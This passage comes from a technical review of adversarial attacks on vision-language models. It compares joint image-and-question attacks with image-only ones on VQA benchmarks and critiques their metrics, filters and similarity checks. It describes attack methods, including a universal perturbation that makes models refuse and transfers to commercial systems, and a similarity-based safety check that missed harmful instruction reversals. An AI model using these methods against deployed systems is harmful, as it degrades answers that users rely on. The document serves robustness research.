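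The older question-only models scored about 8% on TextVQA and 43% on VQAv2. With those scores as *b*, the formula gives limits on the loss of about 76% for TextVQA and 35% for VQAv2. The limit is close to the actual loss on TextVQA and roughly matches it on VQAv2. The match is rough because the question-only scores come from different, much weaker models.

An attack can also push a score below what guessing should achieve by making a model see something that isn't there. Mei and colleagues compared their attack, VEAttack, with an older attack on the vision encoder, VT-Attack. On VQAv2, VT-Attack cut the smaller LLaVA model's score from 74.5 to 21.4, well below the guessing level, while VEAttack left it at 38.4. On TextVQA the two did equally well against that model (10.0 and 10.1), and VEAttack was ahead on average across all three models. Which of two image-only attacks is stronger can therefore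 depend on the dataset too, although VT-Attack ran for 1,000 steps and VEAttack for 100.

Mei and colleagues offer a related explanation for why their attack lowered scores less on VQA than on image captioning, where it removed 94.5% of the score. They measured the attention from the models' output to each part of the input. The average attention to the instructions was 0.47 for VQA and 0.35 for captioning, and attention to the image was slightly lower for VQA. This is consistent with the idea that the question gives the model information it can still use under attack, but attention is only indirect evidence of what determines an answer.

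In Yin and colleagues' experiments, image attacks did worse on TextVQA than on VQAv2, the opposite of what this reasoning implies. The most likely reason is that the researchers kept only questions that all five victim models answered correctly, which probably changed TextVQA much more than VQAv2.

ViLT and VLMo choose their answers from a fixed list. According to Singh and colleagues, a model limited to the 3,129 most common answers could score at most 88.9% on VQAv2, but even with the 8,000 most common it could score at most 48% on TextVQA. In TextVQA, 49.2% of answers are unique, compared with 3.4% in VQAv2. A question about an unusual brand or a license plate would therefore rarely pass the filter.

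The experiment uses 1,000 of the 5,000 questions in TextVQA's validation set. The question-only model's 8% corresponds to roughly 400 of the 5,000. If most of those passed the filter, the image could have hardly mattered for a large part of the sample. Running the victim models on the same 1,000 questions with a blank image would show whether this is the case, but the paper reports no such test.

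The wording of the questions may also matter. TextVQA's questions are about one word longer on average than VQAv2's, often because the writer had to say where in the picture to look, as in a question about which processor brand "is featured on the top left". Replacing a word in that phrase could make the model answer from a different piece of text, which might explain why BERT-Attack does slightly better on TextVQA. However, some of the new answers would be correct for the altered question.

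### Yes/no questions and the rest

The mix of question types is easier to study because the official VQAv2 results are split into yes/no, number and other questions. A model that can no longer use the image can still get about half of the yes/no questions right by guessing, but it has little chance of guessing a name or a colour.

Guan and colleagues report how much accuracy remained after their joint attack, in percent.

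| Model | Yes/no | Number | Colour | Other | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViLT | 28.30 | 2.10 | 1.30 | 3.40 | 13.10 |
| VisualBERT | 40.10 | 1.30 | 3.50 | 0.70 | 16.64 |
| VLE | 23.00 | 2.51 | 0.00 | 1.80 | 9.70 |
| LXMERT | 3.82 | 5.50 | 1.40 | 8.10 | 12.60 |

On ViLT, VisualBERT and VLE, almost all of the surviving accuracy comes from yes/no questions. The results for LXMERT contain an error, since its overall accuracy is higher than its accuracy on any of the four question types, which is impossible for an average. LXMERT appears to be an exception to the yes/no pattern, but this isn't worth explaining until someone corrects the figures.

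The joint attack reduced yes/no accuracy to below 50% on all four models, so it must have often pushed them to the opposite answer rather than just making them guess. Guan and colleagues noticed a bias toward "yes", so questions whose correct answer is "yes" may be harder to attack than those whose answer is "no".

The QAVA experiments show a similar pattern for an image-only attack. The next table gives the percentage of its original score that InstructBLIP retained on each type of question in VQAv2 and in VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. The attacker used ten random questions to build each adversarial image.

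| Question type | VQAv2 | VizWiz |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes/no | 78 | 72 |
| Number | 62 | 28 |
| Other | 33 | 24 |

Number questions withstand attacks much better on VQAv2 than on VizWiz. Counting questions in VQAv2 often have small, common answers, such as "2", while a number in VizWiz is more likely to be something the person needs read from the image, such as an oven's temperature setting. That would explain the difference, though Zhang and colleagues did not examine it.

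Because question types differ so much, their mix alone can change an overall result. The scores by type imply that about 39% of the VQAv2 questions in the QAVA test were yes/no. On that mix, the attack removed 42.5% of the overall score. If yes/no questions made up 5.55%, as in TextVQA, and the other two types kept their relative shares, the overall score would fall from about 69 to 29 with the same scores by type, a loss of 58%.

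A stronger attack doesn't remove the difference between yes/no and other questions. When Zhang and colleagues raised the image budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the yes/no score was still 67.67, while the score for other questions fell to 16.02. Anyone comparing two papers should check that their samples contain similar shares of each question type before attributing a higher success rate to a better attack.

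JMTFA reports results by question type only for its joint attack, and QAVA only for an image attack on different models. These results don't show whether changing both inputs helps an attack more on yes/no questions than on others. It might, because changing the wording could disturb an answer that the model would otherwise guess. But changing one word in a yes/no question can also reverse the true answer, so a changed output isn't necessarily an error.

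### Other and newer datasets

Recent image-only attacks have done the least damage on VQAv2, the dataset that most papers on joint attacks use. The table shows the average VQA score before and after two of these image-only attacks. The QAVA results are for InstructBLIP, and the VEAttack results are averages over its three models.

| Dataset | Attack | Before | After | Share of score lost (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
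| VQAv2 | QAVA | 78.00 | 44.85 | 42.5 |
| OK-VQA | QAVA | 56.9 | 23.85 | 58.1 |
| VizWiz | QAVA | 33.08 | 10.69 | 67.7 |
| VQAv2 | VEAttack | 66.2 | 36.3 | 45.2 |
| TextVQA | VEAttack | 33.3 | 8.1 | 75.7 |

OK-VQA asks questions that need outside knowledge as well as the picture. The datasets also differ in how well the models did before the attack, and a model that barely gets an answer right may be easier to fool. So having fewer guessable answers may not explain all of the larger losses.

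If an image attack makes most answers wrong on a dataset like VizWiz, a joint attack has less room to improve. Joint attacks may therefore look better on VQAv2, where image attacks may leave many answers unchanged. This is only a prediction. QAVA and VEAttack have no joint version to test it with, and the only direct comparison between VQAv2 and TextVQA, for SSP and Co-Attack, showed the opposite.

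Guessing remains a concern with current models, but its extent varies widely. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models that received only the question and a list of possible answers still got 49–60% right, compared with 57–94% when they also had the image. An image attack would have little room to lower the weakest models' accuracy. The answer options presumably helped the models guess.

At the other extreme, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses 540 images from 21 benchmarks, including TextVQA and OK-VQA. Six open models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. A separate language model judged whether each answer was right. Almost every correct answer on these questions depends on the picture, so an image attack could make nearly all of them wrong.

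Singla and colleagues also had a model write four harder questions for each image. Accuracy was lowest on the questions it wrote from the image alone, without seeing the original question. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on these, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. Two attack papers could therefore use the same images and still start from very different sets of correctly answered questions. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers that came with the new questions. If the reviewers had missed some of those errors, an attack could be credited with moving a model away from an answer that was already wrong.

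*HumanVQA* tested each model without the image, using a plain grey picture for models that require one, and then repeated its main analysis on only the questions the model had missed, which left between 317 and 498 per model. Researchers comparing attacks could divide their examples in the same way and report image-only, text-only and joint attack success for each group. A joint attack that owed its lead to disrupting the model's guesses from the question alone would do best on the questions the model could answer without the image, while one that disrupted how the model combines the two inputs should also lead on the rest.

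## What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate is a fraction, and researchers choose both of its parts. Let *K* be the set of examples they keep and *W<sub>i</sub>* the answers they count as wrong for example *i*. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} \mathbb{1}\{f(I'_i,\, T'_i) \in W_i\}$$

The attack supplies only the altered image *I′* and the altered question *T′*. The researchers choose *K*, *W<sub>i</sub>* and a way to decide whether a model's reply belongs to *W<sub>i</sub>*. When people judged the answers in one VLATTACK experiment, they marked 44% wrong, compared with an automatic success rate of 78% under a fixed rule.

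### Which examples stay and which answers are wrong

Yin and colleagues filtered questions differently in their papers on VLATTACK and VQAttack. For VLATTACK, only the model under attack had to give the top-scoring human answer before the attack, whereas for VQAttack all five victim models had to.

If five models each answer 70% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, about 17% of the questions pass VQAttack's filter. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so more would pass. Adding a sixth victim model could change which questions pass, and therefore the success rates on the other five, even if the attacks stay the same.

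The two papers also define a wrong answer differently. Suppose five people call a wall "white", three call it "off-white" and two call it "tan", and an attack changes the model's answer from "white" to "off-white". Under VLATTACK's rule the attack succeeds, because only the most common answer counts as correct. VQAttack's rule accepts a set of answers, so the attack fails if that set includes "off-white". The VQA score would fall only from 100% to 90%. For the same set of replies, VLATTACK's rule can never give a lower success rate than VQAttack's. Yin and colleagues do not say how many people have to give an answer before VQAttack's set includes it, so "tan" may or may not be accepted.

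Some replies are hard to classify under any rule. Yu and Rieser (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, attacked models that answer a series of questions about one image by ranking 100 candidate replies. They counted an attack as successful when the correct reply was no longer ranked first. Respelling "color" as "colour" in a question about a plane changed one reply from "White" to "Not sure", which is more a failure to answer than a wrong answer. Another reply changed from "No pets or people" to "No", which means much the same thing. They therefore also reported a ranking score that gives credit for similar replies. On one model, this score fell by 8.4%, while the strict measure fell by 9.6%.

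Papers such as QAVA report the fall in the average VQA score, so they do not have to classify each answer as right or wrong. This measure is not directly comparable with a success rate.

### The same baselines in two papers

Both papers tested six older attacks on VQAv2 with the same image limit and sentence similarity threshold. In both, the surrogate was pre-trained ViLT and the victim was a ViLT model fine-tuned for VQA. The table shows success rates in percent. R&R (Rewrite-Rollback) is a second text attack.

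| Attack | Input changed | VLATTACK paper | VQAttack paper | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DR | Image | 23.89 | 16.90 | −6.99 |
| FDA | Image | 29.27 | 20.08 | −9.19 |
| SSP | Image | 50.36 | 61.36 | +11.00 |
| BERT-Attack | Text | 17.24 | 15.16 | −2.08 |
| R&R | Text | 8.69 | 7.30 | −1.39 |
| Co-Attack | Both | 35.13 | 50.12 | +14.99 |

The VLATTACK paper reports a sample of 5,000 questions, and the VQAttack paper reports 6,000. At these sizes, the standard error of the SSP difference is about 1 point, so chance cannot explain the difference.

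VQAttack's filter keeps easier questions and its success rule is stricter, both of which should lower success rates. The rates did fall for four of the six attacks, but they rose sharply for SSP and Co-Attack. Something else must have outweighed the filter and the stricter rule for those two, unless they do unusually well on questions that all five models can answer, and neither paper offers evidence that they do.

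Another known difference is DI, which the VQAttack experiments used for every method. But DI added less than 1 point to VLATTACK's image component on ViLT. It might help SSP more, though DR and FDA evidently still performed poorly with it.

The remaining possible causes, none confirmed, include the layers each attack disturbs, the number of steps, Co-Attack's word limit and the victim model's exact weights. Running SSP once and scoring the same outputs under both filters and both success rules could narrow the list. Any remaining gap would have to come from the attack's settings or the victim model.

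The discrepancy matters because it is as large as many of the gains that papers report. VLATTACK leads SSP by 27.7 points in its own paper, but the lead would be 16.7 points against the SSP rate in the VQAttack paper. The second comparison is not valid because the examples differ, but it gives a sense of how uncertain the baseline is.

### When a new question has a new answer

Noise of 16/255 does not change what a photograph shows, so the original answer stays right, but changing a word in the question can change the right answer. In one of Yu and Rieser's examples, BERT-Attack turned "Are they indoors?" into "Are they outdoors?" when substitutes were filtered only by part of speech. A model that switches from "yes" to "no" has answered both questions correctly, but the usual rule counts this as a successful attack. If the model keeps answering "yes", it is now wrong, yet the rule counts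 the attack as a failure.

Let *A*(*I*, *T*) be the answer a person would give. Attack papers normally check only the first of these two conditions:

$$f(I', T') \neq A(I, T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(I, T') = A(I, T)$$

The second condition requires that the change to the question not alter the correct answer. An image-only attack always meets this condition because *T′* = *T*. The usual scoring can overstate a joint attack's advantage over an image-only one, because the joint attack may violate the condition.

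The similarity threshold is supposed to enforce the second condition. VLATTACK and VQAttack both use the Universal Sentence Encoder for this. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested that encoder on news items. Where a text attack had replaced a word, they instead put in a synonym, an antonym, another form of the original word or a random word, and measured how similar the new text was to the old.

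Similarity fell almost equally for antonyms and synonyms, and the scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above even with up to ten random common words swapped in. The news items were much longer than VQA questions, so a single swap might lower the score more in VQA. That would make the filter stricter overall but would not help separate antonyms from synonyms.

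Changes of word form, such as "recommends" to "recommend", scored highest. This may explain why VLATTACK, with its threshold of 0.95, produces questions like "What material is the table make of?". Such changes make the question ungrammatical but usually don't change its correct answer, so a high threshold may preserve that answer in practice even though the score doesn't measure meaning.

Chiang and Lee also examined the replacement words that BERT proposes. When BERT's input included the original word, as in BERT-Attack, an average list of 30 candidates contained 0.14 synonyms in the right sense, 0.58 synonyms in some other sense, 0.09 antonyms and 1.19 other forms of the word. The other 28 had no such relation to the original in WordNet, a lexical database. This is a strict standard, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people whether some of the 28 would be acceptable in context. Still, the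 result means that preserving the question's meaning depends mostly on the filter.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), a more recent audit, explains why similarity thresholds fail. Changing one word is usually enough to reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful rewording may replace nearly every word. For example, the reversal "Are they outdoors?" keeps two of the three words in "Are they indoors?", while the rewording "Is everybody inside?" keeps none. An encoder that responds mainly to shared words will score the reversal higher.

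Frias tested a deployed safety check that was meant to catch changes of meaning in rewritten instructions, and it missed all 56 harmful changes. In one pair, an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness became an instruction to administer it. The similarity between the two versions was 0.9608, above a threshold of 0.95.

However, the encoders did capture some differences in meaning. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the best two of nine encoder set-ups ranked a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79–90% of the time. It was harder to choose one threshold that worked for all sentences. Across five thresholds used in real software, accuracy averaged over the two classes never exceeded 70%, and the median was 52.5%, barely better than guessing. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, and the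 encoders tested did not include the one in VLATTACK.

A sentence encoder also has no access to the picture. Replacing "man" with "person" makes a question ambiguous if the photograph shows three people, but not if it shows one. Yu and Rieser asked people to rate the similarity of "Is the fireplace lit?" and "Is the furnace lit?" from 1 to 4. The average was 2.33 without the image and 1.67 with it, because the picture showed a living room. Across all their questions, the image lowered the average rating only slightly, from 3.56 to 3.52.

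### How often the answer survives

Yu and Rieser also asked people directly whether the original answer was still correct after a question was altered. Three people judged each of 198 altered questions, which were shown with the image and the original answer. By majority vote, the answer was still correct for 86.4% of the questions and no longer correct for 8.1%, and people were unsure about the rest.

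This is encouraging for text attacks, and the questions were about as short as those in VQAv2. But 34.9% of the changes were only between British and American English, and another 19.7% were between singular and plural. The attack succeeded on only 198 of 2,064 examples, and that number fell to 135 when Yu and Rieser raised the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

A stronger attack on text classifiers gave nearly the opposite result. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used a language model to propose substitutes and also let the attack delete words. Human evaluators judged a sample of altered texts from a fact-checking dataset and found that only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Almost all of these texts came from attacks on one classifier. The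 attack had succeeded every time against that classifier, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well meaning was preserved. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model's substitutes caused most of the changes in meaning and that the deletions caused much of the nonsense.

The share of invalid changes can be small or very large, depending on the attack. For VLATTACK on ViLT, the full attack succeeds on 78.05% of questions and its image component on 65.20%, which suggests that at least about 13 points of its successes involve an altered question. If the alteration changed the correct answer to 8.1% of those questions, about 1 point would be invalid, compared with about 8 points if it did so for 63%. The lower figure seems more likely because VLATTACK changes at most one word and has a high similarity threshold, but nobody has measured the actual share.

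JMTFA changes up to three words, and its low human ratings for preserving meaning suggest a larger problem, like the one Morris and colleagues found in attacks on text classifiers.

### VLATTACK's crowd study

Yin and colleagues asked people to check VLATTACK's results. They took 650 random VQAv2 examples and recorded ViLT's answers after an attack by VLATTACK and after one by SSP, the strongest earlier image-only baseline. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the original image and question with each new answer and labeled the answer "definitely correct", "not sure" or "definitely wrong". Three workers judged each answer, and the majority decided the label.

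| Verdict | SSP | VLATTACK |
|---|---:|---:|
| Definitely correct | 413 | 307 |
| Not sure | 58 | 56 |
| Definitely wrong | 179 | 287 |
| Share definitely wrong | 27.5% | 44.2% |
| Automatic success rate | 50.36% | 78.05% |

VLATTACK's lead over SSP shrinks from 27.7 percentage points to 16.6. The "not sure" verdicts explain little of the gap from the automatic rates. Counting them all as wrong would give 36.5% for SSP and 52.8% for VLATTACK, both still far below the automatic rates.

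Most of the gap must therefore come from answers that the automatic rule rejected and people accepted. If the automatic rates also hold for these 650 examples, VLATTACK succeeded on about 507 and failed on about 143. Workers called 307 answers definitely correct, so at least 164 of those must have counted as successful attacks under the automatic rule. For SSP, the same calculation gives at least 90 out of 327. Many of these cases probably result from VLATTACK's strict rule, under which "off-white" is wrong if the top answer is "white". Some workers may also have been lenient.

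The study still supports the claim that VLATTACK beats SSP. Its 16.6-point lead has a standard error of only about 2.6 points, even if we treat the two sets of answers as separate samples. VLATTACK produced 1.60 times as many wrong answers as SSP according to the workers and 1.55 times as many under the automatic rule, so its relative advantage hardly changed. The automatic rule seems to have inflated both attacks' success rates by a similar factor, which makes the gap in percentage points look larger.

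However, the workers saw only the original question. If VLATTACK had changed "indoors" to "outdoors" and ViLT had correctly answered "no", the workers would have judged "no" as an answer to "Are they indoors?" and called it definitely wrong. The study therefore did not test whether the altered questions still had the same answers. Any resulting bias would favour VLATTACK over SSP, because SSP never alters the question.

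A better design would have one group of people answer the altered question from the original picture, without seeing the model's reply. An attack would then count as successful only if their answer matched the original answer and the model's did not. Yu and Rieser's test covers the first half of this, and Yin and colleagues' test covers most of the second.

### Judging free-form answers

Chat-style models make the matching harder, since they may reply with a whole sentence. The scale of the problem is clear from an experiment by Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTAQA*, who compared three automatic methods with human verdicts on 250 free-form answers about images. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

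$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed rate of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the rate expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Exact string matching scored 0.00. It agreed with people on 52% of the answers, apparently because it rejected every answer and about half were wrong. An attack paper that used exact matching on such replies would find almost no correctly answered examples to start from. If it used lenient matching to choose the examples and exact matching to score the attack, even a harmless change to the image would count as a successful attack nearly every time.

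Language models did much better as judges. Kappa was 0.840 for Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, and 0.864 for GPT-5.4. On questions about scientific diagrams, *Diagram-MMU* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.937 between its judge and the majority of three graduate students. The students' agreement with each other was about the same (0.915). That judge could also label a question "unattempted", which would suit attacked models that reply "Not sure".

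Judges are less reliable when the task is less clear-cut. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) covers 400 answers that people had accepted but the VQA formula scored below 0.5. Its judges accepted many of them, particularly long answers and synonyms, but struggled with broad or subjective questions. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), judges scored sets of five replies by how well their meanings agreed. They gave the same score as human experts 66% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time.

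Even a good judge distorts a success rate a little. Let *s* be the true success rate, *a* the chance that the judge rejects a right answer and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The measured rate is

$$\hat{s} = s(1-b) + (1-s)\,a$$

GPT-5.4 disagreed with people on 6.8% of the VISTAQA answers. If *a* and *b* were both 6.8%, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed 6.8% of the time, and a true lead of 20 points between two attacks would shrink to 17.3. If the error rates were the same for both attacks, the measured lead would be smaller than the true lead but would not reverse.

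The judge's errors may not be the same for every attack, though. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judged whether verbs described an image. Both were too lenient, and their errors varied considerably depending on which model's output they judged. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports good agreement among four newer judges, and traces most of the disagreements to leniency or superficial keyword matching. A judge that matches keywords might accept "I can't see a dog" when the right answer is "dog". If one attack tends to produce confident wrong answers and another produces evasive ones, such a judge would make the second attack look weaker than it is.

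A judge for a joint attack also needs a reference answer to the altered question. If it receives the original question and answer, it will repeat the flaw in VLATTACK's crowd study. If it receives the altered question with the original answer, it may mark a correct "no" to "Are they outdoors?" as wrong. Someone still has to look at the picture and answer the altered question before the judge can assess the model's reply.

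## Whether the advantage holds on current vision-language models

Most of the evidence for joint attacks comes from small models that are several years old, such as ViLT and ALBEF. Chat-style models change the comparison in several ways.

Current vision-language models give free-form replies, which are harder to score. The question is also often only part of the prompt, which may include instructions, earlier conversation or text that another program has read from the image. Changing one word then alters a smaller share of the text, and the rest may give the model unaltered information. Large language models might also tolerate rewording because they have seen many phrasings of most questions. The evidence for this is mixed, since text changes often altered GPT-4o's responses in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*. Many of these models are closed, so attackers must rely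 on transfer attacks or query access.

### A generic surrogate with one loss for both inputs

*Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) presents a joint attack that uses one surrogate for every victim model and needs no feedback from the victims. The surrogate has a structure similar to ViLT's and turns an image and a question into one vector. A second network, based on BERT, turns the answer into another vector, after a language model expands any one-word answer into a sentence. Training pulls the vector for each image-question pair toward the vector for its own answer and away from those for other answers.

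The attack reverses this. Let *E* be the surrogate, *A* the answer encoder and *y* the correct answer. The attacker looks for an altered image *I′* and question *T′* that lower

$$\cos\big(E(I', T'),\, A(y)\big)$$

The image change uses PGD with a budget of 8/255. For the question, the attacker keeps a score for every word in the vocabulary at every position and draws words according to those scores. A method called Gumbel-Softmax makes each draw a smooth blend of words, so that gradients can adjust the scores. The text search minimises the same cosine plus two penalties:

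$$\cos\big(E(I', T'),\, A(y)\big) + \lambda_1 N(T') + \lambda_2 D(T, T')$$

*N* is high when a language model finds the new question unlikely, and *D* is high when the question's meaning seems far from the original's. At every step, the attacker draws a question, pairs it with the current altered image and updates both, so the image and text changes can adapt to each other throughout the attack. Co-Attack and CoGA instead finish one change before starting the other.

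The table shows success rates on VQA in percent. GIT is an older model that writes its answers as text.

| Attack | Input changed | ViLT | BLIP | GIT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SSP | Image | 50.36 | 11.84 | not reported |
| BSA | Image | 65.20 | 25.04 | not reported |
| BERT-Attack | Text | 17.24 | 21.04 | not reported |
| Co-Attack | Both | 35.13 | 14.24 | 51.16 |
| VLATTACK | Both | 78.05 | 48.78 | 78.82 |
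| Coordinated framework | Both | 94.3 | 91.0 | 80.43 |

The new attack beats VLATTACK by 16 points on ViLT, 42 on BLIP and less than 2 on GIT, with half the image budget. Ramesh Babu and colleagues give the ViLT lead as 21 percent, which is the relative increase.

These leads are hard to interpret because the comparison seems to mix different experiments. The older attacks' rates on ViLT and BLIP match those in the VLATTACK paper, while the new attack's rates come from a separate sample of 1,000 questions that all the victim models had answered correctly. VLATTACK's 78.82% on GIT also equals its published rate on another model, OFA. If that number came from the VLATTACK paper, the GIT column compares attacks on two different models.

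The BLIP column may have the same problem. The experimental setup lists BLIP as a victim model, but the section describing the victim models covers InstructBLIP, a chat-style model. If the 91.0% was measured on InstructBLIP, it is the framework's only result on a chat-style model, and the baselines it is compared with were measured on a different model.

More importantly, Ramesh Babu and colleagues did not test their image attack or text attack alone, so it is unclear how much of the 94.3% requires both changes. The text attack could account for a lot of it. It has no cap on the number of changed words, and its loss rewards moving away from the original answer, which the attack can do by turning the question into one with a different correct answer. The penalty on *D* discourages this but does not prevent it, and no human checked the altered questions.

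The framework led VLATTACK by only 6 to 13 points on a visual reasoning dataset, where the model judges whether a sentence is true of a picture. The 42-point lead on BLIP could therefore reflect something specific to VQA, such as the many ways a reply can fail to match the expected answer.

### One change for every image and every prompt

Fang and colleagues tested models built on large language models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Their attack, Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy (MMAS), is universal, meaning that it adds the same pattern to every image and makes the same learned change to every prompt. It is designed to make the model reply "I am sorry" whatever the image or task.

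The image pattern starts as a patch of texture, 64 by 64 pixels, that the attacker tiles across the picture. The prompt change is a vector added to the numerical representation of the text, with an L2 norm of at most 0.5. To improve both, the attacker adds a little random noise to each change, queries the model and estimates which direction lowers the loss. With *V* a set of images, *Q* a set of prompts and *y\** the target reply, the attacker minimises

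$$\frac{1}{|V||Q|}\sum_{v \in V}\sum_{q \in Q}\Big[L(v+\delta_v,\, q+\delta_q) + \lambda R\Big], \qquad L = -\log P(y^* \mid v+\delta_v,\, q+\delta_q)$$

where δ<sub>v</sub> and δ<sub>q</sub> are the image and prompt changes. The extra term *R* is supposed to make the two changes reinforce each other:

$$R = \big\|\nabla_{\delta_v} L \cdot \nabla_{\delta_q} L\big\|_2$$

Fang and colleagues write that *R* encourages the two gradients to align, but the attacker minimises *R*, and a product of gradients is smallest when they are at right angles or close to zero. The two gradients also have different numbers of entries, so their dot product is undefined without a further step, which the paper doesn't describe. Optimising the two changes together may still help, but *R* doesn't explain why.

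The description of the attacker's access is also inconsistent. The attacker supposedly sees no confidence scores, but computing *L* requires the probability of the target reply. Adding a vector to the prompt's representation also requires more access than a normal chat interface gives.

#### Results on MS-COCO and VQAv2 images

The table shows how similar the models' replies were to "I am sorry", measured with a sentence encoder and averaged over classification, captioning and two kinds of VQA prompt. A higher score means a stronger attack. The image-only column gives the better of two universal image attacks.

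| Images | Model | No attack | Best image-only | MMAS |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MS-COCO | LLaVA | 0.356 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| MS-COCO | MiniGPT-4 | 0.412 | 0.844 | 0.894 |
| MS-COCO | Flamingo | 0.443 | 0.832 | 0.895 |
| MS-COCO | BLIP-2 | 0.462 | 0.799 | 0.849 |
| VQAv2 | LLaVA | 0.447 | 0.803 | 0.853 |
| VQAv2 | MiniGPT-4 | 0.470 | 0.853 | 0.903 |
| VQAv2 | Flamingo | 0.344 | 0.827 | 0.874 |
| VQAv2 | BLIP-2 | 0.352 | 0.830 | 0.880 |

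The joint attack, MMAS, leads in every comparison, but its lead is suspiciously regular. Fang and colleagues tested four models on three sets of images, one generated with DALL-E 3. In nine of these twelve combinations, MMAS scores exactly 0.050 above the better image-only attack and exactly 0.080 above the weaker one on all four tasks. Separate measurements would hardly ever produce identical gaps 36 times, and Fang and colleagues do not comment on the pattern. Relying on the size of this lead would be unwise until someone reruns the experiment.

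The image budget is unclear too. It is 8/255 in the attack settings and 16/255 in the implementation details.

#### Removing the text or the image part

The ablation on LLaVA with the DALL-E 3 images is more relevant to the comparison because it separates the two inputs. The "general" VQA prompts could apply to any picture, and the "specific" ones are about the picture shown.

| Version | Classification | Captioning | VQA, general | VQA, specific | Average |
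|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 0.310 | 0.420 | 0.472 | 0.495 | 0.424 |
| MMAS, image change only | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.438 | 0.829 | 0.693 |
| MMAS, text change only | 0.624 | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| MMAS, both but not optimised jointly | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.710 | 0.841 | 0.793 |
| MMAS, full | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.872 |
| Best outside image-only attack | 0.785 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.853 | 0.822 |

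On average, the full attack beats its own image component by 0.179 and its own text component by 0.191, but it beats the outside image-only attack by only 0.050. Changing both inputs without joint optimisation does worse than the outside attack, so the choice of baseline matters here, much as it did for Co-Attack.

Most of the average gap between the full attack and its image component (0.104 of 0.179) comes from general VQA prompts. On these prompts, the image change alone scores 0.438, slightly below the score with no attack, which is odd because the outside image attack reaches 0.804. On specific VQA prompts, which are closer to ordinary VQA, adding the text change raises the score by only 0.074.

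### Whether a learned prompt is comparable to a changed word

MMAS changes the prompt with a learned vector instead of substituting one word. The vector can shift the whole prompt slightly, while a substitution completely changes only one position. The attacker can also adjust the vector in small steps, much like pixels, instead of choosing from a short list of substitutes. These differences make the learned vector a stronger tool, but the same vector has to work for every prompt, while BERT-Attack can pick a new word for each question.

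We cannot tell from the limit of 0.5 which change is larger, because that depends on how far apart real words lie in the model's representation space, and Fang and colleagues do not report those distances. A person also cannot read a vector and judge whether the answer should stay the same.

The target reply, "I am sorry", also makes the comparison harder, because an attacker who fully controlled the text could tell a chat-style model to give that answer. A text attack on such a model is only informative if it preserves the original question, and the L2 limit doesn't guarantee this. The ablation is evidence that both inputs can steer the reply, but it doesn't show whether swapping one word in a VQA question would add anything to an image attack.

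Fang and colleagues compared MMAS with CroPA, the image-only attack from *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, using success rates instead of similarity. They tested both on OpenFlamingo with MS-COCO images. CroPA succeeded on 96% of the specific VQA prompts and MMAS on 99%. On general VQA prompts, the rates were 90% and 95%. CroPA had full access to the model while MMAS had less, but CroPA's 96% success rate left little room for a text change to improve results on the specific prompts.

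The results on closed models look much better for MMAS. Fang and colleagues built the attacks on LLaVA and transferred them to three commercial models, with these success rates in percent:

| Attack | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| CroPA | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| MMAS | 41.3 | 37.9 | 49.6 |

This comparison does not include the image component of MMAS alone, so the gain could come from an image pattern that transfers better. It is also unclear how the text change was applied to these models, which accept words but not arbitrary vectors. If they received only the altered images, the result would be evidence for a good image attack.

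### How context in the prompt weakens image attacks

Researchers have studied image-only attacks on these models since at least 2023, when Schlarmann and Hein published a workshop paper, cited by Zini and colleagues, on the robustness of multi-modal foundation models. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues examined how the prompt changes the effect of such attacks. They attacked only the vision encoders of LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and their standard settings included PGD at 8/255.

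The attack harmed the models' image descriptions much more than their answers on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures. Cui and colleagues tested the descriptions by checking whether each one could retrieve a correct caption. InstructBLIP's score fell from 37.82% to 1.9%, BLIP-2's from 32.34% to 1.4% and LLaVA's from 36.58% to 13.1%. Under the same budget, accuracy on ScienceQA fell by less than 7%, even though the encoders' accuracy at matching images with captions dropped below 1%.

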